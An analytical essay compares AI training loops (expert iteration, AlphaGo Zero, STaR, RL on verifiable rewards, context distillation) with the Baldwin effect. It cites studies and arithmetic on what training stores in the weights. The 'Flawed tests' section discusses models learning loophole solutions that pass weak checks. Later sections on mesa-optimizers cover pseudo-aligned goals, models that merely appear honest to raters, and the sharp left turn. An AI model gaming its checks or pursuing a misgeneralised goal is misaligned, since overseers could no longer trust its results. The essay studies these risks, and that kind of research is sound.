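Search followed by distillation ends much as the Baldwin effect does, with a network producing directly what it first had to find by trial and error. But the process is mostly Lamarckian, because training copies the search's solutions into the weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is closer to the Baldwin effect, though it can strengthen the search instead of replacing it.

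### The loop and its arithmetic

The method repeats four steps:

1. The network generates many candidate solutions to each problem.
2. A test, such as comparison with a known answer, picks out the candidates that work.
3. Training makes the network more likely to produce these solutions on its first try.
4. The improved network searches again, on the same problems or on harder ones.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of finding a solution in 100 tries. If distillation raises its success rate to 10%, the chance that all 100 tries fail is about 1 in 38,000.

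The fourth step matters most for problems that were almost out of reach. Suppose a single try at a harder problem succeeds 0.01% of the time, so 100 tries solve it 1% of the time. If training on the easier problem also raises the single-try rate tenfold, 100 tries solve the harder one 9.5% of the time, and the second round produces successes to learn from much more often than the first.

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms follow the same formula. An organism with k undecided genes gets 1,000 guesses, each with probability p = 1/2^k of success, so with ten undecided genes its chance of succeeding at least once is 62%. This is close to the 63% above because the number of tries is again about 1/p. The organism's expected fitness is 1 plus 19 times the average of 1 − (1 − p)^n for n from 0 to 999. In both cases, repeated tries turn a spike into a slope that is steep where success is rare and almost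 flat where it is common.

The flat part is the hiding effect, and distillation largely avoids it. The table compares how strongly three kinds of training raise the right answer's score, using the same measure as the earlier calculation for prompts. The comparison assumes that each problem has one solution and that distillation keeps one success for every problem the search solves.

| Success rate per try | Success within 100 tries | Push from rewarding a single try | Push from rewarding success within 100 tries | Push from copying a success found in 100 tries |
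|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 99.997% | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.90 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 0.25 | almost 0 | 0.50 |

Rewarding a network for succeeding within 100 tries is the Baldwinian arrangement, since it scores the network only after it has searched. This reward helps greatly at first, but once the success rate per try reaches 10%, further improvement earns almost no extra reward. Training the network to copy a successful answer keeps raising the success rate until it gives the right answer nearly every time. For evolution to make a behavior fully innate, learning it must carry a fitness penalty. Distillation builds an equivalent penalty into the training target.

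The formula applies to one problem at a time. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 120 competition mathematics problems, and it succeeded in 10.3% of its tries. With 256 tries at each problem, it solved 62% of them, because its success rate was far higher on some problems than on others. If the rate had been 10.3% on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them.

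### Expert iteration, AlphaGo Zero and STaR

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the loop as "expert iteration" in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their slow "expert" played the board game Hex by searching through possible continuations. A network, the fast "apprentice", learned to predict the expert's moves and then guided the expert's next search. The system started with no knowledge of strategy and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

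DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, did the same for Go. It began with random play and ran 1,600 simulations before each move. The search gave better move probabilities than the network alone, so training moved the network's probabilities toward the search's. Training also taught the network to predict the winner.

The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated only 3,055. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. So the weights absorbed roughly what search had contributed to that earlier program. Assimilation was substantial, but the network alone never caught up with the full program because search also improved when a better network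 guided it.

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to written reasoning. A language model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it only on reasoning that ended in a right answer. When the model was wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, asked it to write reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. On a test of commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 36.6% with a few worked examples in the prompt to 68.8% after training without the hints and 72.5% with them. Each round of training restarted from the original model, so the solutions carried over to the next round but the trained weights did not.

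### Does rewarding success create new abilities?

Developers now train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and a program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a common method, subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the marks' standard deviation. If one of eight attempts is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training then makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

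If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing directly from that problem. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that this happens 92.3% of the time when the success rate is 1%, and 43% of the time when it is 10%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, examined whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

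During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model instead raised success well above the base model's across the whole range of attempts.

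A model can improve on average and still lose coverage. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.01%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 40%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.7% to 51%.

Zhou attributes the loss to chance. A rare correct solution may not appear in any of the groups of answers sampled during training, while training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied and the solution rarer still. If the model stops producing the solution, training can no longer reward it. This resembles drift in Hinton and Nowlan's population, where an allele that disappears can't come back without mutation.

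To test a remedy, Zhou first sampled the base model eight times on each training problem. If all eight attempts failed, training on that problem kept the model's probabilities close to the base model's instead of applying rewards.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| With protection for hard problems | 29.0% | 73.0% |

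The improvement appeared in all three training runs, though they all used the same model. Zhou's evidence that the losses occur on problems with rare solutions is weaker. The paper reports that coverage of these problems fell by 39 points, but it also lists more lost problems in this group than in the whole set, which can't be right if both counts cover the same problems.

Zhang and colleagues looked at which of the trained model's choices produced the improvement. Training had raised their 4-billion-parameter model's success on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

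Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places reduced its success from 10.0% to 4.5%, so the trained model's advantage depended partly on choosing the right word at the right moment. Training seems to have built in a fairly small set of decisions that steer abilities the base model already had, which is closer to a bias for learning than to a stored answer.

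Training also reduced variety. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. At 256 attempts, the two models solved almost the same share of problems (61.6% and 61.4%), while a mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The useful decisions therefore don't require losing that much variety. Zhang and colleagues note that the mixture's higher score doesn't show that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce, since the mixture draws on both models.

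Other researchers dispute that the base model sets a limit. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can also extend what a model can solve. It identifies the obstacle as that the model gets no reward on the problems that most need new reasoning. It also proposes a reasonable test, under which training has added an ability if the model now solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

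AlphaGo Zero shows that this kind of loop can go far beyond its starting point, since a network playing at random would almost never produce a master's game. AlphaGo Zero always had something to learn from, because one side wins every game however badly both play, but hard mathematics problems may offer no successes at all. The findings of Yue and colleagues are therefore good evidence of how reinforcement learning affected the models they tested, but they don't establish a limit on what longer training, better-ordered problems or search with other tools could achieve.

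The distinction between new and existing abilities is also partly a matter of degree. A model that finds a solution once in a billion attempts can solve the problem only in a technical sense. If training raises that rate to once in ten, users have in practice gained a new ability.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation replaces the search with a helpful prompt. It trains a "student" model to respond without the prompt as a "teacher" model does with it. The two often start as copies of the same model. Researchers at Anthropic described the technique in 2021 and used it to make a model behave as if its prompt contained a long series of example conversations between people and an AI assistant.

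Early versions trained the student on the teacher's answers, so it got no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answer and used the teacher to judge every token. At each position, training reduces

Σ s(v) ln(s(v)/t(v)),

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v. If the student gives "multiply" 70% and "divide" 30%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%, the sum is 1.03. It is zero when they agree.

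Ye and colleagues used the method to store lessons from experience. A model worked through 30 problems and wrote general lessons after each, for example that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. The collected lessons became the teacher's prompt. The table gives results for the sets of lessons chosen because they helped most on separate problems. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are text versions of small puzzle games.

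| Task and model size | Accuracy without lessons | With lessons in the prompt | With lessons in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 75.0% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion | 6.3% | 31.4% | 38.3% |
| Sokoban, 4 billion | 9.4% | 48.4% | 53.9% |

The students did better than the same model with the lessons in its prompt. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students saw during training, but some of the lead may come from how the researchers picked the final models. They saved a version every two training steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, an advantage the untrained models didn't have.

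The method's accuracy on Sokoban fell from 53.9% to 18.8% when the teacher was a constantly updated copy of the student rather than a frozen model. In mathematics, putting earlier problems and answers in the prompt without turning them into lessons reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%. Putting the largest model's lessons in smaller models' prompts also harmed the smaller models, although distilling the lessons from the large model helped.

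### When the old prompt comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, gave each student the prompt it had learned from, and accuracy fell in eight of 14 combinations of model and task. Seeing the prompt again should make no difference to a student that has absorbed it.

The clearest case was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering medical questions. Before distillation, the prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Of the questions it answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with the prompt. This rate reached up to 41.2% in the puzzle games, but the model's moves there were partly random, so some wins would have become losses anyway.

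Xun Wang and colleagues point out that training adjusts only the student's behavior without the prompt and leaves its behavior with the prompt unconstrained. Another possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that the model overshoots because its weights already supply the adjustment and it still responds to the prompt. An organism in Lande's model would also overshoot if its inborn trait reached the new optimum before its plasticity declined.

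Their remedy trains the student to give the same answers with the prompt as it gives without it. This reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 cases, from 15.7% to 1.6% for the Llama model. But where the student still benefited from the prompt, the remedy could remove the benefit. In one Frozen Lake test, the win rate with the prompt fell from 86.5% to 70.1%. They trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

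### From an agent's experience to an image model

*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to the full loop, because the researchers searched again after distilling. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. In their system, an agent rewrote the user's request as a better prompt, checked the image against a list of requirements and tried again if necessary, up to five attempts. The agent also collected reusable advice, which the researchers call skills.

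The teacher saw the request and the agent's best prompt, while the student saw only the request. Training compared the changes the two would make to the image at each step of the student's own process. The researchers then deleted the agent's skills and let it develop new ones around the improved image model. The scores are averages over four tests.

| Image model | Alone | With the agent but no skills | With the agent and its skills |
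|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 60.52 | 79.28 | 81.83 |
| After distillation | 65.09 | 82.33 | 84.16 |

Distillation transferred only about a fifth of the agent's original benefit (4.57 of 21.31 points) to the weights. Part of that benefit came from checking images and choosing the best, which a prompt can't convey. But after distillation, the agent did slightly better without skills than the original agent had with them, so the old skills had become largely unnecessary. New skills then raised the average further, although they lowered the score on one of the four tests from 73.68 to 69.45.

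Wenxuan Wang and colleagues tried a better test of the prompts, keeping only those whose images met more requirements than images made from the original request. Surprisingly, this left the average after distillation practically unchanged, at 65.14. The filter also removed many training examples, which may have canceled any benefit. The prompts that work best for an agent may also not be the easiest for an image model to learn from. The study covered one image model and one complete cycle, so it doesn't show whether repeated cycles would keep improving the results.

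### Flawed tests

Organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's model had to recognize when they had succeeded, and a training loop similarly depends on its test to identify success. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts solve a problem properly and another 2% pass the test without properly solving it. A search of 100 attempts then has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes, but two thirds of the passing attempts are wrong. Distillation trains the model on these wrong attempts too, so the next search starts from a model that is more likely to produce them.

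The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If the model can't solve a problem at all, every attempt that passes is a false success. Longer searches are also more likely to find rare loopholes. A loophole that one attempt in 10,000 exploits on average has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models solved. The trained model produced at least one valid solution for 23 of 25 grade-school math problems, but for only four of six harder competition problems. The base model did so for 24 of 25 and five of six. The samples are small, but a loop that checks only the final answer would also have rewarded the invalid solutions.

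Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave advanced models 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and had them edit a small language model's weights directly, without gradient descent. With the edits that Claude Fable 5.1 completed, the small model reached 88.5% accuracy with no examples in its prompt, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model with all 16.

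When Skianis and Likas phrased the tasks as questions, accuracy fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples still reached 89%. When they told the editing models in advance that the score would cover four wordings, average accuracy across those wordings rose from 32% to 78%. Most of the failure therefore occurred because the original test was too narrow.

### Baldwin or Lamarck?

Of the three inheritance regimes, context distillation is closest to the Lamarckian one, because the teacher's adjustment to its prompt is temporary and training writes that adjustment into the student. The edits Skianis and Likas studied are an even clearer case. In 89 of the 138 runs they classified, the editor's main strategy was to measure the change the examples caused inside the small model and build that change into its weights. This is the backward step that Turney considered hard to build even in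 software, though the tasks here were very simple.

Expert iteration, AlphaGo Zero and STaR are Lamarckian in a looser sense. They train a network to copy better answers or moves, and gradient descent has to find weights that produce them. STaR is more Lamarckian when it uses hints, because the model then learns from reasoning that it wrote with information it won't have later.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. If the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gradient of the success rate is

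∇p = p × (average gradient of the log-probability of successful attempts).

Rewarding success pushes the weights in the same direction as imitating the model's own successful attempts, but the strength of the push depends on p. In a strictly Baldwinian process, like the one that produced Fernando and colleagues' evolved networks, the details of the successful attempt would disappear.

Reinforcement learning is nevertheless closer to the Baldwin effect in what it selects for. The model reasons at length before answering, and the reasoning disappears when the context ends. As in Mayley's simulation, rewarding only the result creates little pressure to do without the learning that produced it. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote 6,504 tokens per problem, while the base model wrote 3,248. Training had made its search longer and more successful, which resembles the first phase of the Baldwin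 effect, when selection favors plasticity. Distilling the answers without the reasoning would provide the second phase, but by copying rather than by selection.

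## What does the comparison predict about which capacities training fixes?

The comparison makes four predictions about what training stores in the weights, and researchers can test them on language models:

1. Facts and skills that stay the same throughout training go into the weights.
2. Details that vary stay in the context if the prompt gives them reliably.
3. If many varied tasks have something in common, training fixes it as a procedure or a bias for learning.
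4. Whatever the context or a tool supplies cheaply stays outside the weights, unless training penalizes its use.

The evidence supports the third prediction best. The evidence for the first is mostly about how often facts appear rather than how long they stay true, and nobody seems to have tested the final clause of the fourth.

### How often a fact must recur

The more often a fact appears in training, the more likely a model is to recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this in many languages. The relationship appeared early and grew stronger during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes earlier research showing that larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions.

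There is no fixed number of repetitions after which a model knows a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures recall as a function of how many times the model has encountered the fact.

The first prediction is probably about how often a fact comes up before it changes, which depends on both its frequency and its stability. A fact that appears in one of every million documents and changes after ten million documents gives a model about ten chances to learn each version. A fact that is 100 times as common but changes 100 times as often gives it the same number of chances. Studies of frequency alone therefore can't test the prediction.

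Storage also takes up space in the network. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a lower limit on how much. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible set of facts. It follows that

P ≥ (number of facts × average bits per fact)/b.

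They tested this with small transformers that learned the birthplaces, birth dates, addresses and occupations of made-up people. There were 7 possible birthplaces and 16,800 possible birth dates, and the average fact contained 7.8 bits. The transformers needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact, so they stored roughly one bit per parameter. Earlier research on language models found about two bits per parameter. When members of a family usually shared a birthplace, address and occupation, the transformers needed fewer parameters, because they could store the pattern once.

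Storing facts can also harm a model's other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 facts. The models then did worse at choosing plausible endings for sentences, especially the small models and those that had many facts to learn. So a fact that a model rarely needs may not be worth storing, even if it never changes.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

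*Memory vs. Context?* uses the men's football World Cup to explain why it matters whether a model relies on memory or context. Argentina won in 2022 and lost the title to Spain in 2026. A model trained between those years may have stored that Argentina are the champions, but a prompt can include the later result. For its main experiment, the paper gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked them for the capital.

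Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, partly because small models may never have memorized it. For instance, none of the GPT-2 models could say who wrote the books in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt. In 17 of the 31 models, memory also had more influence on answers about countries that people write about more often, but this was not true of the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

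The wording of the prompt could matter more than either factor. Changing the form of the question shifted how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by 95 percentage points. One 2.8-billion-parameter model followed the false statement in 29% of its answers, but in 93% when a passage about plant cells was added between the statement and the question. The same passage had the opposite effect in some other models. How much a model relies on its context is therefore not fixed.

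Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 factual questions. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory first and then saw the sentence as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

In this second test, the prompt also contained the model's own earlier answer, so the context supported both sides. Models gave up well-known facts less readily, which is clearer evidence that the weights matter. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure facts but only 53.8% of the best-known ones.

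Models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document, and 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. But *Task Matters* found that stored knowledge still interferes when a model should rely only on the context.

A model that accepts London as the capital of Poland may still have stored Warsaw, so these experiments can't test the second prediction. Uzunoglu and colleagues provide better evidence. Their models did worse when tested without documents if they had been fine-tuned with more relevant documents.

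### From separate facts to a general procedure

Houliston and colleagues also trained networks to look facts up instead of recalling them. To answer a question about someone's birthplace, a network had to write a database query containing the word "birthplace" and the person's name, then copy the result into its answer.

Networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorized their database. On databases with new facts, they did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. Above that number, they learned the general rule for writing a query, which also worked for new facts, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing. Gibson and colleagues found a similar threshold with Markov chains.

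The leveling off agrees with a second proof by Houliston and colleagues, that a transformer with at most eight layers can look up any number of facts in a database. The transformer's size depends on the number of kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and occupations, but not on the number of people in the database. They also taught existing language models to use the tool in fewer than 20 training steps, and the models' other abilities hardly changed.

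Models can also learn a procedure for managing their own context. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let models edit the text in their context, for example by deleting useless search results. Reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of research questions from 28.8% to 42.5%. Skill at managing documents helps with every question, whereas the details of the documents are of little use for the next question because each one brings up different documents.

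### When a tool makes storage unnecessary

The networks with a database are also the best evidence that facts can stay outside the weights if a tool supplies them. But their training required a query for every question, so the experiment doesn't show that training would favor looking up answers over storing them if both were possible.

Moving experience into the weights can also fail. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an embodied agent succeeded in 49 of 100 attempts when it could retrieve past experience into its context, and in 26 of 100 when researchers trained the experience into its weights instead. Ye and colleagues had more success with distilled lessons, which worked slightly better in the weights than in the prompt. The outcome therefore depends on the task and the training method.

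A penalty for using a tool should favor storing answers in memory. Suppose a right answer earns one point, the tool is always right, and each use deducts c points. Recalling the answer is then better if memory is right more than 1 − c of the time, which is 95% if c is 0.05. This is the earlier condition for when the benefits of plasticity outweigh its disadvantages, applied to a case where the tool is a perfectly reliable cue.

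But if training only rewards a model, penalizing tool use may not be enough. A model that always uses the tool never practices recalling the answer, so its recall may never become accurate enough to replace the tool. Training would then have to supply the answers directly, as distillation does.

Shao and colleagues used a related penalty. Among successful attempts at the same problem, those that used less computation than average got a bonus and the others lost some reward. For example, if two successful attempts used 80 and 120 units of computation, their adjustments would be +0.2 and −0.2, multiplied by a fixed weight. After training, the model was more accurate and used 12% less computation. This shows that a penalty can make a model use its context more efficiently, which is different from storing what the context contained.

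### Ready-made responses or a search

The third prediction leaves open what kind of procedure training will fix. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training produces a network that itself searches for solutions. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap's designer did the search for a good design.

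Suppose training rewards a network for getting through a maze. If the maze is always the same, the network can store a list of turns. If there are thousands of mazes, it must either store thousands of lists or learn one method of finding a route.

Hubinger and colleagues express this choice as a division of effort. Let P be the total amount of optimization that training can do, N the number of situations that need different behavior, and x the amount that goes into building a search procedure. If this procedure contributes f(x) in every situation, the total for each situation is

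(P − x)/N + f(x).

The x spent on the search procedure helps in all N situations, while the remaining P − x has to be divided among stored responses to each one. The best x is where f′(x) = 1/N, so if search has diminishing returns, the best x grows with N. For example, if P is 100 and f(x) = √x, the best x is 4 for four situations, 25 for ten, and all 100 for twenty.

They also argue that a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behavior, so training that favors simple networks may favor search. Penalizing the time a network takes to respond should instead favor stored responses, because most of their computation is done during training. A time penalty would therefore act like the cost of learning in Mayley's simulation.

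The argument is theoretical, and the evidence supports only part of it. More varied data led small transformers to learn general methods, but those methods copied or averaged information from the context instead of searching through plans. The formula also assumes that each situation needs a separate response. Go has far more positions than any program can play through, yet AlphaGo Zero's network played well without search. Similar positions often call for similar moves, so training can store patterns that work in many positions.

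### Would training store a goal?

Applied to goals, the predictions give different answers for different kinds of training:

- If training rewards the same goal in every task and the prompts never state it, the weights should come to hold that goal or something that leads to the same behavior.
- If each prompt states a different goal, the weights should hold the ability to work out the goal from the prompt, together with a general tendency to pursue it.
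- If every prompt states the same goal, there is less pressure to store it, and a model may pursue it less when the statement is missing. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect.

Most language models probably combine the first two cases. Users ask for different things, but developers reward some qualities, such as honesty, in almost every conversation. The model should then infer each task from its context, and training should fix in the weights a tendency to be honest, or to appear honest to whoever assigns the rewards.

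We can't tell from the predictions which of several constant features will become the goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door is red. The agent may learn to go to doors or to go to red things. Both goals earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its goal agrees with the training objective on past data but not on all the data it might later encounter. Varying the color of the doors during training would remove this particular ambiguity.

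They also distinguish between writing the objective itself into a network and writing in a pointer to the network's own understanding of it. In the second case, the weights would store an instruction like "do what these people want", and the network would infer what they want from its input. The same tendency could then produce different behavior as the network's understanding changed.

A model may also behave sensibly without a stored goal of this kind. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person in effect asks what someone like them does in a similar situation. Explicit rules, such as laws, guide behavior as part of the context, while implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone, become stored in long-term memory.

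On this account, people's preferences depend on their role and situation, and no built-in reward is needed to explain them. The theory is about people and uses language models as an analogy, so it isn't evidence about what a particular model has stored. But it shows that consistent behavior may come from a consistent context and a stored sense of what is normal there, without an internal search for ways to achieve a goal.

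### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate how a trained system's goal could differ from its training objective. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet some people choose not to have children. They call the analogy evocative but say it wouldn't hold up under close scrutiny. Later writers have relied on it more heavily.

One such use is the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas just as the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Something similar supposedly happened to humans when their abilities outgrew what evolution had built in. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human case by the loss of almost everything an animal learns when it dies. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20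 years, and few of their results outlast the animal. Once culture preserved even a small part of them, human abilities grew much faster than genetic evolution allowed. Pope argues that AI training has no comparable store of discarded learning that could suddenly become available.

Pope also rejects comparing ancestral humans to a system in training and modern humans to the same system in use, because people alive today learned their values in the modern world. They are more like a new system trained on different data than like an old system in an unfamiliar setting.

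Critics have replied that Pope overstates how much of what animals learn is lost when they die, since many young animals learn from older ones, as Baldwin's idea of social heredity recognized. They also say that even if Pope has explained one episode in human history, evolution can still be relevant to other questions about AI. For example, it can show that selecting for a result doesn't necessarily produce something that wants that result. Pope's objection is a strong one against using human history to predict a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but it doesn't refute this more modest point.

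Steven Byrnes proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

| Biology | Comparison used for the Baldwin effect | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers writing the code |
| Genome | Weights | Code for training and running the network |
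| Learning during life | In-context learning | Training |
| Adult behavior | Output | Behavior of the trained network |

Byrnes argues that automated search is good at designing programs that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are simpler but take a lot of compute to run, so people design them directly. If AGI is a learning algorithm, people will probably design it too, and what a network learns in training will resemble a person's knowledge more than their instincts.

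Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 learned in training how to learn from its context, but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Critics reply that general methods with enough computation have often done better than human designs. In a small example of this, models that Shao and colleagues let manage their own context did better than systems that followed human-written rules. In-context learning is itself learned, so the first comparison applies to existing networks, whatever later systems look like. Byrnes's comparison better explains how a network acquires detailed knowledge and habits from its training data.

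Alex Turner made a related argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Each brain learns its own concepts, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the concept of death. Genes therefore can't make people fear death by detecting that thought and attaching fear to it. They have to work indirectly, through simpler signals such as pain and through the way the brain learns.

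One reply is that indirect methods can be precise. An innate reaction to a simple cue can teach the brain which of its learned concepts goes with that cue. If snakes attract a baby's attention, learning can later connect that reaction to a full concept of snakes. This reply is consistent with the evidence that the peripheral parts of human skills become innate more readily than the central ones. It also leaves Turner's main claim intact, because genes still don't specify the concept itself.

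### Which differences break which predictions

Gradient descent changes the same weights that hold a network's concepts, so it avoids the obstacle that Turner describes. In animals, general tendencies become innate more easily than detailed content, but training can directly store detailed content, such as the random birth dates of thousands of made-up people. The third prediction therefore can't mean that training stores only procedures and biases. A network may learn a general method and later memorize the individual cases as well. Training may also be able to store a more detailed goal than evolution could, though the red doors show that the goal won't necessarily be the intended one.

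The first prediction can fail when training doesn't penalize the use of context. Ku and colleagues' networks, for example, kept copying permanent labels from prompts that were always correct. A long prompt takes extra computation, but ordinary training doesn't penalize this. Unchanging facts are therefore most likely to go into the weights if the training prompts often omit them or state them incorrectly.

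The second prediction depends on developers' choices. An animal's environment determines which conditions vary and which cues are reliable, but developers can repeat a rare fact thousands of times, randomize a detail that is constant in the real world, or remove a helpful document from half the prompts. So how often something changes in the world is not enough to predict whether a model will store it in its weights. Developers who want a model to store a fact should keep it constant in training and often leave it out of the prompt. If they want the model to read a detail from the context instead, they should vary it and state it correctly every time.
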